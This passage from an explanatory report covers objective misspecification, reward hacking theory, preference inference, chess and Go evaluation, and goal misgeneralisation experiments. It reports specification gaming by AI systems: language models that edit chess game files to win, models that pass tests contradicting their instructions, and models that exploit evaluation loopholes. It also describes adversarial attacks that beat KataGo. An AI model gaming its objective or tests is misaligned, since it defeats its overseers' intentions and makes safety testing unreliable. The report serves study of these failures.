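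Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulated a system that recommends content. Its designers cared equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but told it to maximise only revenue and engagement. The total value rose at first, levelled off and then fell. The designers eventually ended up worse off than at the start, whichever two of the four attributes they put in the objective.

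These results depend heavily on the robot never stopping and the objective never changing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that two changes to the model help.

- **Keep the omitted attributes where they are.** Any gain by a suitable objective is then a real gain. But the robot would have to avoid disturbing a long list of things that nobody has told it about.
- **Update the objective as the world changes.** The human includes whatever she currently values most for the resources it uses, then revises the list. In the timetable, she would ask for more test practice at a = 1 and stop the program at a = 5.

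Updating the robot's objective works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the human to react. If the robot might drastically reduce an attribute missing from its objective for almost no gain, the safest choice is to switch it off at once. The human must also be able to switch it off, which the robot in the off-switch game allowed only under certain conditions.

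Adding something to an objective can be as bad as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a goal by way of a stepping stone, and whose designers mistakenly give it a small reward for being on the stepping stone. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1,000, but the agent can reach it only once every 100 steps because it then has to spend a long time elsewhere. The goal therefore earns an average of 10 per step. If standing on the stepping stone earns 50 per step, an agent that maximises its average reward will stay there and never reach the goal.

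Economists knew about such problems long before AI researchers did. An employer who can't observe everything a worker does has to pay for something measurable, and the worker may then neglect what isn't measured. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects this research to work on AI objectives.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when a proxy is certain to cause harm. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when such harm is impossible. They call a proxy and the true objective *hackable* if, for some two ways of behaving, one scores higher by the proxy and the other by the true objective. Otherwise the proxy is *unhackable*, and improving the proxy score can never make the true result worse.

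Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If she rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although she would prefer the other two. If she rewards it for both the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to her.

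The owner can also safely ignore small differences in value, within limits. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, she can reward each with 1 point. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, this is no longer safe, because the robot would clean the attic and the bedroom for 2 points rather than the kitchen for 1, and she would get a value of 2.5 when she could have had 3.

Omitting the kitchen from the proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 by the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. One that always cleans the kitchen, and also cleans the bedroom half the time, scores only 0.5 but is worth 1.5.

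Skalse and colleagues proved that if a robot can freely vary the probabilities of its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two treats all behaviour as equally good. This is because a robot's expected reward depends linearly on how often it does each thing. If two linear scores don't increase in exactly the same direction, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds if we consider only behaviour that scores close to the maximum on the proxy.

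If the robot is limited to a finite list of behaviours, there is always at least one unhackable proxy that distinguishes between some of them without simply copying the true ranking. But designers need to know the true objective to check that they have found one.

The definition is very strict. A dishwashing robot's proxy counts as hackable if some behaviour that leaves the dishes dirty would solve climate change, but nobody worries that the robot will find that behaviour while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues note that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest weighting each pair of behaviours by how likely training is to encounter it, which would require a theory of how training searches. Until then, they recommend that developers use learned rewards to train a system under controlled conditions, then check its behaviour separately before deploying it.

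### Reading a goal from behaviour

If nobody can write the whole intention down, a machine could try to learn it by watching what people do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that behaviour alone can't reveal the intention, even if the machine knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

They describe a person with two components. The *reward function*, R, is what the person wants. The *planner*, p, is everything that turns wants into actions, including skill, habits and biases. Together they produce the person's behaviour, π, so that p(R) = π. The machine sees π and has to work out both R and p. But for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever the person wants.

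Suppose a chess player captures a rook with her queen and loses the queen to a pawn. Most people would call the capture a blunder, but her moves also fit other explanations.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary blunder | To win | She plans ahead but missed the pawn |
| Fully rational | To make exactly the moves she makes | She always does what is best for her goal |
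| Fully anti-rational | Not to make the moves she makes | She always does what is worst for her goal |
| No goal | Nothing | She makes these moves regardless |

If a chess player wins nine games out of ten, she may want to win and be good at chess, or she may want to lose and be bad at losing on purpose. We can't tell which by watching more games. To reject the second explanation, we have to assume that she is at least somewhat good at getting what she wants.

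Kripke made a similar point about broken adding machines and working quus machines. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They also show that if a machine knows a person's behaviour but assumes nothing about how she plans, then whatever it does for her, there is a possible goal for which it does at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

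### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists normally choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program can generate the chess player's moves from the simplest explanation of her behaviour, and a few more lines turn those moves into the fully rational, fully anti-rational or goalless explanation. So none of these three can be much longer than the simplest explanation.

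Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function is also simple and requires only two minus signs. It turns "wants to win and mostly plays well" into "wants to lose and mostly fails to".

A defender of Occam's razor can object that even a small difference in length matters. Under a standard simplicity weighting, each extra binary digit halves a theory's probability, so ten extra digits make it about a thousand times less likely. If a person's real wants and habits are the shortest program for her behaviour, they should be more probable than the versions that merely repackage them.

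Two points in the paper limit this objection. First, a program's length depends on the programming language, and changing the language can easily add or remove ten digits. Second, Armstrong and Mindermann assume only a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign have short descriptions, and no accepted definition singles out one such language.

They also doubt that the sensible explanation is the shortest, because it has to specify which regularities in behaviour are biases and how large each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A program can predict the payments from this pattern alone, but to say what people really wanted, it also has to separate taste from bias, and people from different cultures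 disagree about what counts as irrational. They argue for this conjecture but don't prove it, so a defender of Occam's razor can reasonably remain unconvinced.

*Preferences as an instinctive stance* argues that it matters which explanation is right even if they all predict the same moves, because in this setting we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them, not only to predict what they will do. A coaching program that accepted the sign-reversed explanation would predict the chess player's moves as well as any other, but it would help her lose.

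### What an assumption about people can buy

In the off-switch game's formula for human error, the chance that a person allows an action depends only on U/β, where U is the action's value and β measures how erratic she is. The robot can therefore infer U from her choices only if it assumes a value for β. If she allows the action 73% of the time, then given β = 10, the robot can calculate that U is 10. Without a value for β, it can't rule out U = 20 and β = 20, or U = −10 and β = −10, which give the same 73%. The negative β would describe someone who tends to choose whatever is worse for her.

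Amin and Singh (2016), whose work Armstrong and Mindermann build on, noted that multiplying all of a person's values by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best for her, so mistakenly doubling them all is often harmless. They also showed that observers can resolve another kind of ambiguity by watching a rational person in a wide enough range of situations. Doubt about whether she is rational is harder to remove, because the same doubt arises in every new situation.

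Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that machines need *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting sensibly, which observation alone can't supply. People evidently share many of these, since they often agree about one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, a 2019 conference submission, as a promising first attempt. Its method first assumes that people are roughly rational and make random errors, then adjusts its model of the planner to fit behaviour with systematic errors. This gets around the theorem only by assuming that the true planner is close to the starting point.

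### Mistaken choices in economics

Economists have traditionally made a much stronger assumption, called *revealed preference*, that what people choose is what they prefer. The economist Kirby Nielsen gives an example in Caltech's *Mistakes and rethinking behavioral economics*. Under this principle, if you pick apples instead of oranges at the shop, you prefer apples. To an economist who relies on it, telling you that you really like oranges more "sounds crazy".

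Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, describe the assumption that people always choose what they want as a hypothesis of "100 percent rationality". It makes every preference easy to infer from choices, but it also implies that a chess player who loses a queen wanted to lose it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept the assumption as a useful approximation in many cases, but object that failing at something achievable doesn't show that someone wanted to fail.

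Kőszegi and Rabin think that economists can infer people's preferences better by assuming specific mistakes. In an example from *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences* (2008), a person watches a coin land heads six times in a row, then arranges to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails in a row, he does the opposite. If he knew that heads and tails were equally likely, he would have no obvious reason to switch. But if he commits the gambler's fallacy, he thinks that a run of heads makes tails more likely. He is then attaching blueberries to the result he expects, so he must like blueberries more.

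Supposing that he made a mistake explains the switch and also implies a preference we can check, since he should choose blueberries over huckleberries when no coin is involved. If we suppose instead that he simply enjoys betting on a change, we learn nothing about which fruit he likes. The example is a good reply to the claim that we can't know people's preferences once we admit they make mistakes. It doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, who say an observer needs assumptions about how people reason, because the economist makes such an assumption.

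Another approach is to ask people which rules they want to follow. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid subjects to say which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. A typical axiom is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The subjects then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke an axiom they had endorsed, they could reconsider, and many revised their choices to fit the axiom.

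This is good evidence that some choices are mistakes by the chooser's own standard. The objective a person would endorse on reflection can differ from the one her choices seem to reveal, and she can sometimes say so. Treating the revised choice as her real preference still requires an assumption. A sceptic could count the revision as more behaviour to explain, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

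### How far the assumptions reach

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Maier and colleagues apply the law to general-purpose AI systems and make the bold argument that developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimise them. Their argument relies on recent proofs about *tails*, meaning how common extreme values are.

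Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate systems whose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. A test measures quality exactly, except that a bug adds 100 points to the scores of ten candidates, regardless of their quality. If the developer picks at random from the top half of the scores, the average quality is about 7.5. If she picks from the top ten, she is choosing only among candidates whose scores the bug raised, and their average quality is about 5. Stricter selection gives a worse result because the bug's errors are larger than any real difference in quality. If the bug also lowered the quality of the systems it affected, strict selection could do worse than choosing at random.

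Selecting harder keeps helping when extreme quality is more common than extreme error. Maier and colleagues argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for complex human preferences can go wrong in many ways. They add that developers can't know which case applies, or find the point where further optimisation starts to do harm, because nobody can express the intention mathematically.

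The tail proofs cover particular families of probability distributions, and it is an open question whether any given real system belongs to one of the harmful families. Without knowing this, people can stop optimising too early as well as too late. A school that feared the turning point and left its timetable at a = 1 would give up 0.47 of the value it could have had. If it let the program run to a = 10, it would lose 1.31 compared with the best timetable. A strict limit on optimisation makes most sense where going too far would be much worse than stopping early and nobody could reverse it. Maier and colleagues believe this is true of advanced AI, because they expect capable systems to resist correction. That expectation is a separate premise, and Thorstad thinks the case for it is incomplete.

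A school could also find its turning point without a formula, by noticing that pupils were getting worse at everything except tests. The human who updates the objective in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model makes this kind of correction. The model assumes that she can see the result and judge it correctly, which she may not do if the omitted attribute is hard to observe or the damage appears late. In their proofs, and in those of Skalse and colleagues, the intention is always available as a second formula, such as √a + √b, to compare with the written objective. Developers of real systems have only the written objective, so they can't calculate their turning point.

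## Evidence from chess and Go, where a move can be checked

The rules of chess define winning, losing and drawing, and a player normally wants the best result available, so the intention behind a move is closer to being written down than in most activities. For positions with only a few pieces, programmers have also compiled tables of the exact result of every legal move, so anyone can look up whether a machine's move was an error. Go has no such tables for the full board, but its rules still determine who has won.

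### Tables of perfect play

An *endgame tablebase* stores the result of every position with a given set of pieces under perfect play by both sides. A program builds it by working backwards. It first lists every position in which Black is in checkmate, then every position in which White can give checkmate on the next move, then every position in which all of Black's moves allow that, and so on. It does the same for checkmates of White. Any position it never reaches is a draw. By 2018, programmers had completed tables for the more than 420 trillion positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

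A tablebase gives an exact definition of error. A move is an error if and only if it worsens the result under perfect play, by turning a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. No move can improve the result, because the value of a position is already the value of its best move.

By this definition, an inefficient move is not an error if it keeps the win. With a king and queen against a lone king, White can force checkmate within ten moves from almost any position, but a program could move its queen about for 40 moves first without making an error. In a lost position, no move is an error, even one that gives away a queen. Shannon's score made error a matter of degree, but a tablebase result can only be a win, a draw or a loss.

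The tables themselves can be wrong. In *Chess endgames*, Bourzutschky, Tamplin and Haworth describe how they guarded against errors when calculating six-piece tables. They tested the tables for consistency, compared them with earlier researchers' results, and found a published figure of 27 moves that should have been 28. They also recorded a digital fingerprint of every file, which helped them recover almost all of the 0.6 terabytes of data put at risk by a disk crash.

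### A correct table that gives up a win

Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves in a row without a capture or pawn move. Many tablebases ignore this rule. They record whether a position is a win and how many moves the win takes, and a program that follows them picks the move that leads to checkmate soonest.

In one position from Bourzutschky and colleagues, White has a king on c2 and bishops on e4 and f4. Black has a king on a4 and knights on a2 and g6. It is White's turn, and the bishop on e4 can take the knight on g6 without being recaptured.

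| White's move | Result without the fifty-move rule | Result with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bishop takes the knight on g6 | Win, with checkmate by move 67 | **Draw** |
| Bishop from f4 to d6 | Win, but more slowly | Win, with checkmate by move 75 |

A table that minimises the number of moves to checkmate selects the capture, which leaves White with two bishops against one knight. White can win from there if the game can go on long enough, but with the best defence Black can keep the knight for 54 moves and claim a draw after 50. Tables that minimise the number of moves to the next capture select the same move, since it is a capture. The winning move captures nothing, but it leads to a capture or checkmate within 28 moves, before Black can claim a draw.

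Every entry in the first table is correct. The capture does lead to the quickest checkmate, which takes 67 moves. The fault is in the choice of what to minimise, because the quickest checkmate is not always a win under tournament rules. Haworth had warned in *Strategies for Constrained Optimisation* (2000) that optimal play by the usual measures "does not guarantee feasible wins". This is a small, fully worked case of misspecification, in which the objective differs from the intention by a single rule.

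Testers could easily miss this error. With two bishops against two knights and White to move, the fifty-move rule turns about half of White's wins into draws, whatever White does. In another 1.75%, White can still win, but only by taking longer to make the next capture than the older tables recommend. In most of the other winning positions, a program that followed the older tables would appear to play perfectly.

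The remedy is to build the 50-move rule into the table. A program that uses such a table wins every position that it can win under the rule, provided the count of moves without a capture or a pawn move starts at zero. Huntington and Haworth (2015), in *Depth to mate and the 50-move rule*, calculated results for every possible count. In one of their positions, White has two pawns against one and can give checkmate in 9 moves. If Black could claim a draw after one more move without a capture or a pawn move, White has to push a pawn immediately, and checkmate then takes 138 moves. Whether the quick route is an error therefore depends on the count as well as on where the pieces stand.

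Huntington and Haworth also question whether the fifty-move rule belongs in the standard at all. They call it a "rule of play", which Ruy López introduced in 1561 for the convenience of professional coffee-house players, and they would like the very long wins to count as part of chess. Correspondence players already have something like this, because since 2014 the International Correspondence Chess Federation has let them claim a win on the basis of a six-piece tablebase, without applying the fifty-move rule. The position with the two bishops has six pieces, so taking the knight throws away the win at a tournament board but keeps it in a correspondence game under the federation's rules.

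Players also care about how hard a move is for their opponent to answer, which even a table with the right rules leaves out. In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally correct, but some give a human opponent many more chances to go wrong. Bourzutschky and colleagues suggest choosing between such moves with a model of how the opponent tends to err. The program would then judge moves by probabilities, and its ranking of them would depend on the opponent.

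### How a chess website labels blunders

Most positions in a game have too many pieces for a tablebase, so players who want to find their errors rely on a chess engine, a program that searches ahead and estimates who is better. The website Lichess uses the engine Stockfish, which gives its estimate in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. Lichess converts an advantage of c centipawns into a percentage chance of winning, W:

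W = 50 + 50 × (2/(1 + e^(−0.00368208c)) − 1)

W is 50% when c is 0 and about 68% when c is 200, an advantage of two pawns. The constant comes from fitting the curve to real games.

The labels depend on how far a move lowers this percentage. In a Lichess forum thread, *What is the difference between blunders, mistakes and inaccuracies in chess mean?*, one player insists that an error is a move that changes the result. Another replies that on Lichess "it is just mathematics" and quotes the site's code. By the thresholds in that code, a fall of 15 percentage points is a blunder, a fall of 10 is a mistake and a fall of 5 is an inaccuracy. The formula gives different labels to moves that lose the same two pawns' worth of advantage:

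| Evaluation before the move | Evaluation after | Chance of winning | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −200 | 50.0% → 32.4% | Blunder |
| +500 | +300 | 86.3% → 75.1% | Mistake |
| +1,000 | +800 | 97.5% → 95.0% | None |

This is sensible advice for people, because losing two pawns matters more in a level game than in one they are winning easily. But it is a different standard from the tablebase's. A move that takes the evaluation from +800 to +300 lowers the estimated chance of winning by about 20 percentage points and counts as a blunder, though White may still have a forced win. A move that turns a draw into a loss gets no label if the engine doesn't find the loss and the estimate falls by only 3 points.

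The curve also depends on whose games it is fitted to. According to *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, Lichess based it on games by players rated 2300 on the site, so it underestimates how often grandmasters win from a given advantage. A curve fitted to grandmasters' games would put some moves on the other side of a threshold. Lichess could reasonably have chosen different players and thresholds.

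### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

AlphaGo chose its moves to maximise its estimated chance of winning, regardless of the margin. If one move gave a 95% chance of winning by one point and another gave an 85% chance of winning by 20 points, AlphaGo would play the first. A commentator counting territory might well call that move weak because it gives up 19 points, but a one-point win counts the same as a 20-point win. The criticism would be right only if the margin mattered, for example because the players had bet on it.

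It was hard to tell from the commentary when AlphaGo had made a mistake. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) describes moves that surprised the experts in the second game, which AlphaGo won. According to the news report *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result*, commentators on the fourth game wondered whether its baffling moves were mistakes or further unusual strategies that would work.

AlphaGo made at least one mistake in its fourth game against Lee Sedol. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) reports that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. Lee then played a brilliant move 78, and AlphaGo replied badly at move 79 and resigned after 180 moves.

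Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, posted during the game that AlphaGo had made a mistake at move 79 but "thought" it was doing well, and that it "realised" its error only at move 87. According to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), he then explained that both words referred only to the output of the value network, the part of AlphaGo that estimates the chance of winning from a position. Its estimate was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87.

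AlphaGo's loss doesn't by itself prove that its 70% estimate was wrong, just as rain doesn't by itself prove that a 10% forecast of rain was wrong. Go involves no luck, so under perfect play each position is already won for one side, and a figure of 70% can only be a forecast of how imperfect players will do from there. The sudden fall in the estimate between moves 79 and 87 is stronger evidence of a mistake. The only new information was the moves themselves, and AlphaGo chose half of them. Either the earlier estimate had missed something already on the board, or AlphaGo made further errors in the meantime, or both. Without a table of perfect-play results for the full board, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

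AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, favoured the first explanation. In a statement beSUCCESS published, he said it is hard to know where "holes in its knowledge" will appear because AlphaGo improves by playing against itself, and that a strong player might push it into one. He added that DeepMind found it hard to discover such weaknesses from internal tests.

### A random move by Deep Blue

A baffling move can also come from a bug. In 1997 the world champion Garry Kasparov played a rematch against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. He won the first game in 45 moves, but Deep Blue's 44th move, rook to d1, had no obvious purpose. Kasparov reportedly took it as a sign that the machine could calculate further ahead than he could. Fifteen years later Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's three designers, told the writer Nate Silver that the program had been unable to select a move and had picked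 one at random (Klint Finley, *Wired*, 2012).

Campbell was in a position to know about the bug, so the evidence that it existed is fairly good, but it rests only on his recollection long after the event. The evidence that the bug mattered is much weaker. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* treats the idea that it won Deep Blue the match by unsettling Kasparov as speculation, and notes that IBM fixed it before the second game. Finley's report also quotes a grandmaster who admired the move as an example of "defending while ahead". That can hardly describe the 44th move of the first game, since Deep Blue was losing and resigned one move later. The grandmaster was probably talking about another game, and the story seems to have combined two moves.

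If Campbell is right, the move was an error judged by how the program was supposed to work, which was to choose moves by analysis, but it may not have been an error judged by the result. If Deep Blue was already lost, as its resignation suggests, no rook move could have made the result worse, though there were too many pieces on the board for a tablebase to confirm that the position was lost. And if the move frightened Kasparov, it helped IBM more than a sound one would have.

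### Go programs that miss an encirclement

Lee Sedol found AlphaGo's weakness during a game, under time pressure. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a program to search for weaknesses in KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays better than any human. Their program learned by playing against KataGo repeatedly, and didn't need to be good at Go in general.

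The winning strategy exploits the basic rule that a group of connected stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. The attacker leads KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to defend the ring until it is too late, and loses a large part of the board at once.

The attack still beat KataGo when KataGo searched further ahead, using up to ten million *visits* per move (roughly the number of positions it examined). One author, a Go expert, learned the strategy and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help, so the attack doesn't depend on outcalculating KataGo.

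KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to its training, which made the attack harder but did not remove the weakness. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested the repair by training one of the earlier attackers further. It found a new version of the trick, with a larger and more oblong ring, and beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in 56% of games, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. Wang and colleagues had achieved a higher rate against a KataGo without the extra training. The attackers also won less often when KataGo searched more.

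A misunderstanding about the goal can't explain these losses, because KataGo's developer wanted it to win, its training rewarded winning, and the rules of Go determined that it had lost. KataGo repeatedly misjudged ring-shaped groups. This looks like what learning theorists call estimation error. KataGo learned mostly from games against itself, and if neither side ever attacks a ring in this way, training can't correct the misjudgment. People called KataGo superhuman because of its record of victories, but that record was little evidence of how it would play in positions that strong players never reach.

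The rules award the game to whoever finishes ahead, so the test is fair even if no sensible opponent would play like this and human players can punish the attacker's strange moves. Someone who only wants KataGo to analyse ordinary games could still decide that the weakness doesn't matter for that purpose, but they would be judging it by their own intention, which is narrower than the rules.

### Winning by altering the game

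A machine can also get the result it was asked for without playing chess. In a 2025 Palisade Research study, summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), language models losing to Stockfish altered the game's files in a substantial share of trials instead of playing on.

If the instruction was to win, a model that edited the game files to show a won position succeeded by the wording of the instruction. It failed by the rules of chess, which don't let a player rewrite the board. Arguably it didn't satisfy the instruction either, since nearly everyone would take "win" to mean "win by legal moves". But that reading relies on what people generally mean when they ask someone to win at chess, which the written instruction may not have stated.

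Suppose a model deletes Black's queen from the file that stores the position and then plays the ending flawlessly. A tablebase would not detect the deletion, because it evaluates only moves. It would count zero errors, since every move the model made afterward kept the win.

More calculation doesn't seem to cure this behaviour, which is an example of *specification gaming*. The term means scoring well on a written objective in a way that the designers did not want. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found it in reasoning models from all the frontier AI companies, and more often when the models put more effort into reasoning. In chess, more searching normally brings a program closer to the best move, but if altering a file counts as an option, it also makes the program more likely to find that option.

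In the chess study, the rules of the game determined which moves were legal, but someone who asks a model to make a website more popular has no comparable list. If the model buys thousands of fake visitors, the owner will probably call that cheating, but if it writes a misleading headline, two owners might disagree about whether it has made an error.

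## Experiments on trained systems that pursue the wrong goal

A trained system can pursue the wrong goal even when its objective is exactly what people wanted. During training, it may learn to do something else that happens to score well, and keep doing it when it no longer scores well. By contrast, a model that buys fake visitors for a website is scoring well on a badly written objective. Researchers call the first kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*. They have produced it on purpose in small games, where they can check both what the system was rewarded for and what it does.

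### Telling a bad objective from a badly learned one

In a footnote to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give a simple way to tell the two failures apart. A system that games its specification scores highly on the written objective, while one that has learned the wrong goal scores poorly. Suppose a park robot earns a point for each piece of litter it puts in a bin, and all the litter in its training happened to be red. If it learned to collect red objects instead of litter, it would score poorly in a park where the litter is other colours.

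| What the robot does in a new park | Points | Kind of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tips out the bin and collects the same litter again | Many | Specification gaming |
| Skilfully bins red toys and leaves white paper on the grass | Few | Goal misgeneralisation |
| Drives into a hedge and stays there | None | Lack of skill |

Gaming is hard to count, because somebody has to decide whether a high score came from an honest solution. ImpossibleBench (2025) avoids this problem by giving language models programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might specify a program that calculates factorials, which should return 6 for an input of 3, while the test passes only if the program returns 7. A correct program fails that test, so any program that passes must have broken the instructions.

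Passing a test doesn't show why the model broke its instructions. A programmer who finds that a test conflicts with a written request may reasonably guess that the test is more up to date, and a model could follow the test for the same reason. We could call the result cheating only if we knew that the instructions took priority and that the model had been told so.

The problem seems to be growing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, which makes safety testing before release less reliable.

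### The coin experiment

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by *reinforcement learning*, which makes an agent more likely to repeat the kinds of action that led to a numerical reward. The agent received a reward of 10 for touching the coin and no reward for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

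The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its skill had carried over to the new levels without the goal of getting the coin. An agent that had only memorised a series of key presses would have died early, and nobody could have told what it was trying to do.

The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" both earned 10 every time in the training levels, so training did not favor the first over the second. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it.

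How often the agent gets the coin is a poor guide to whether it is pursuing the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a program that only moved right, sometimes jumping or ducking, got it in 55.5%. The trained agent could have gained the extra 3.6 percentage points just by being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

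(Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with an imaginary one that couldn't see the coin at all, and found that theirs missed the coin somewhat less often. So the coin may have had a slight pull. The two groups used different baselines, and their figures aren't directly comparable.)

Armstrong and colleagues were promoting a proprietary remedy, which looks for several goals that would explain the same rewards. It found two, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. The researchers suggest showing a person one picture of success under each goal and asking her to choose. Once the method had the right answer, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 65.4% for an agent that pursued both goals without asking anyone. The comparison with the ordinary agent is a little unfair, because the improved agent had also practised in levels of the new kind,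 though without rewards. Still, the person's choice supplied the part of the intention that the original training levels had left out.

### Which wrong goal the agent had learned

"Go to the wall" describes the agent's behaviour in training as well as "go right" does, because the coin was always beside a wall. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour can't determine which goal an agent has without further assumptions, but an experiment can rule out particular candidates. To test "go to the wall", Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

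The agent had two trained parts, though. The *actor* chooses the moves, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, which training uses to improve the actor. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor moved right, and neither part had learned to value the coin. It is misleading to describe such a system as having a single goal, because the actor's moves and the critic's estimates point to different goals.

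In another experiment, the designer's intention was unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The researchers say this was goal misgeneralisation if the agent was meant to collect lines. The same behaviour would have been a success if the designer had wanted yellow things, and the agent could not have learned from its training which she wanted.

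They also proposed a formal test of whether a failing system is pursuing any goal. It compares how probable the system's path would be if the system were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the system were following arbitrary rules. In a small grid, the test gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to an agent that reliably went to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to one that wandered after starting from an unfamiliar square. The calculation becomes impractical in larger settings, and it depends on a prior guess about which goals are likely. The test also identifies only a pattern in behaviour, so an agent could pass without representing a goal internally.

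### Following a bad guide

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes further examples, including one that researchers hadn't set out to create. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. During training it shared the game with an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always used a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too, losing points at each wrong sphere, even though it could observe its running reward.

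When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. This loss of skill did less damage, because an agent that does nothing normally scores 0 or 1, while one that competently follows a bad guide scores well below zero. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that an incompetent system can do harm only by accident, whereas a competent one can use its skill to bring about a bad result.

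Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown letters and then evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model responded with "What's 6?" The prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, so this response violated it. The model had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering, which was consistent with all ten examples.

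Shah and colleagues subtitled their paper "Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals", using "specification" to mean only the reward or scoring rule. In this report the word also covers the training data, so the specification in these experiments was incomplete, and it is fairer to say that a correct *objective* isn't enough. The wider definition also makes the remedy easier to understand, which is to include the missing situations in the training data. In one of their games, agents trained on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. Agents trained on episodes four times as long had already encountered that situation and went back to collecting apples.

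But designers can only add the situations they think of. Nobody training the coin agent on the original levels would have seen anything wrong with it.

### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reward changes an agent by making some of its actions more likely in some situations. It doesn't follow that the agent wants reward or has any notion of it. On this view, it is a mistake to say that the coin agent failed at its goal of earning reward, because that may never have been its goal.

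Turner gives the example of a robot that a person trains by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led the robot to put the trash away, such as recognising a wrapper and reaching for it. Suppose the robot later works out that the button changes it. It could press the button itself, but it has no obvious motive to, because training has so far strengthened only the behaviour that gets trash into the can. Turner reserves the name "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably choose reward if it had to choose between getting reward and completing the task.

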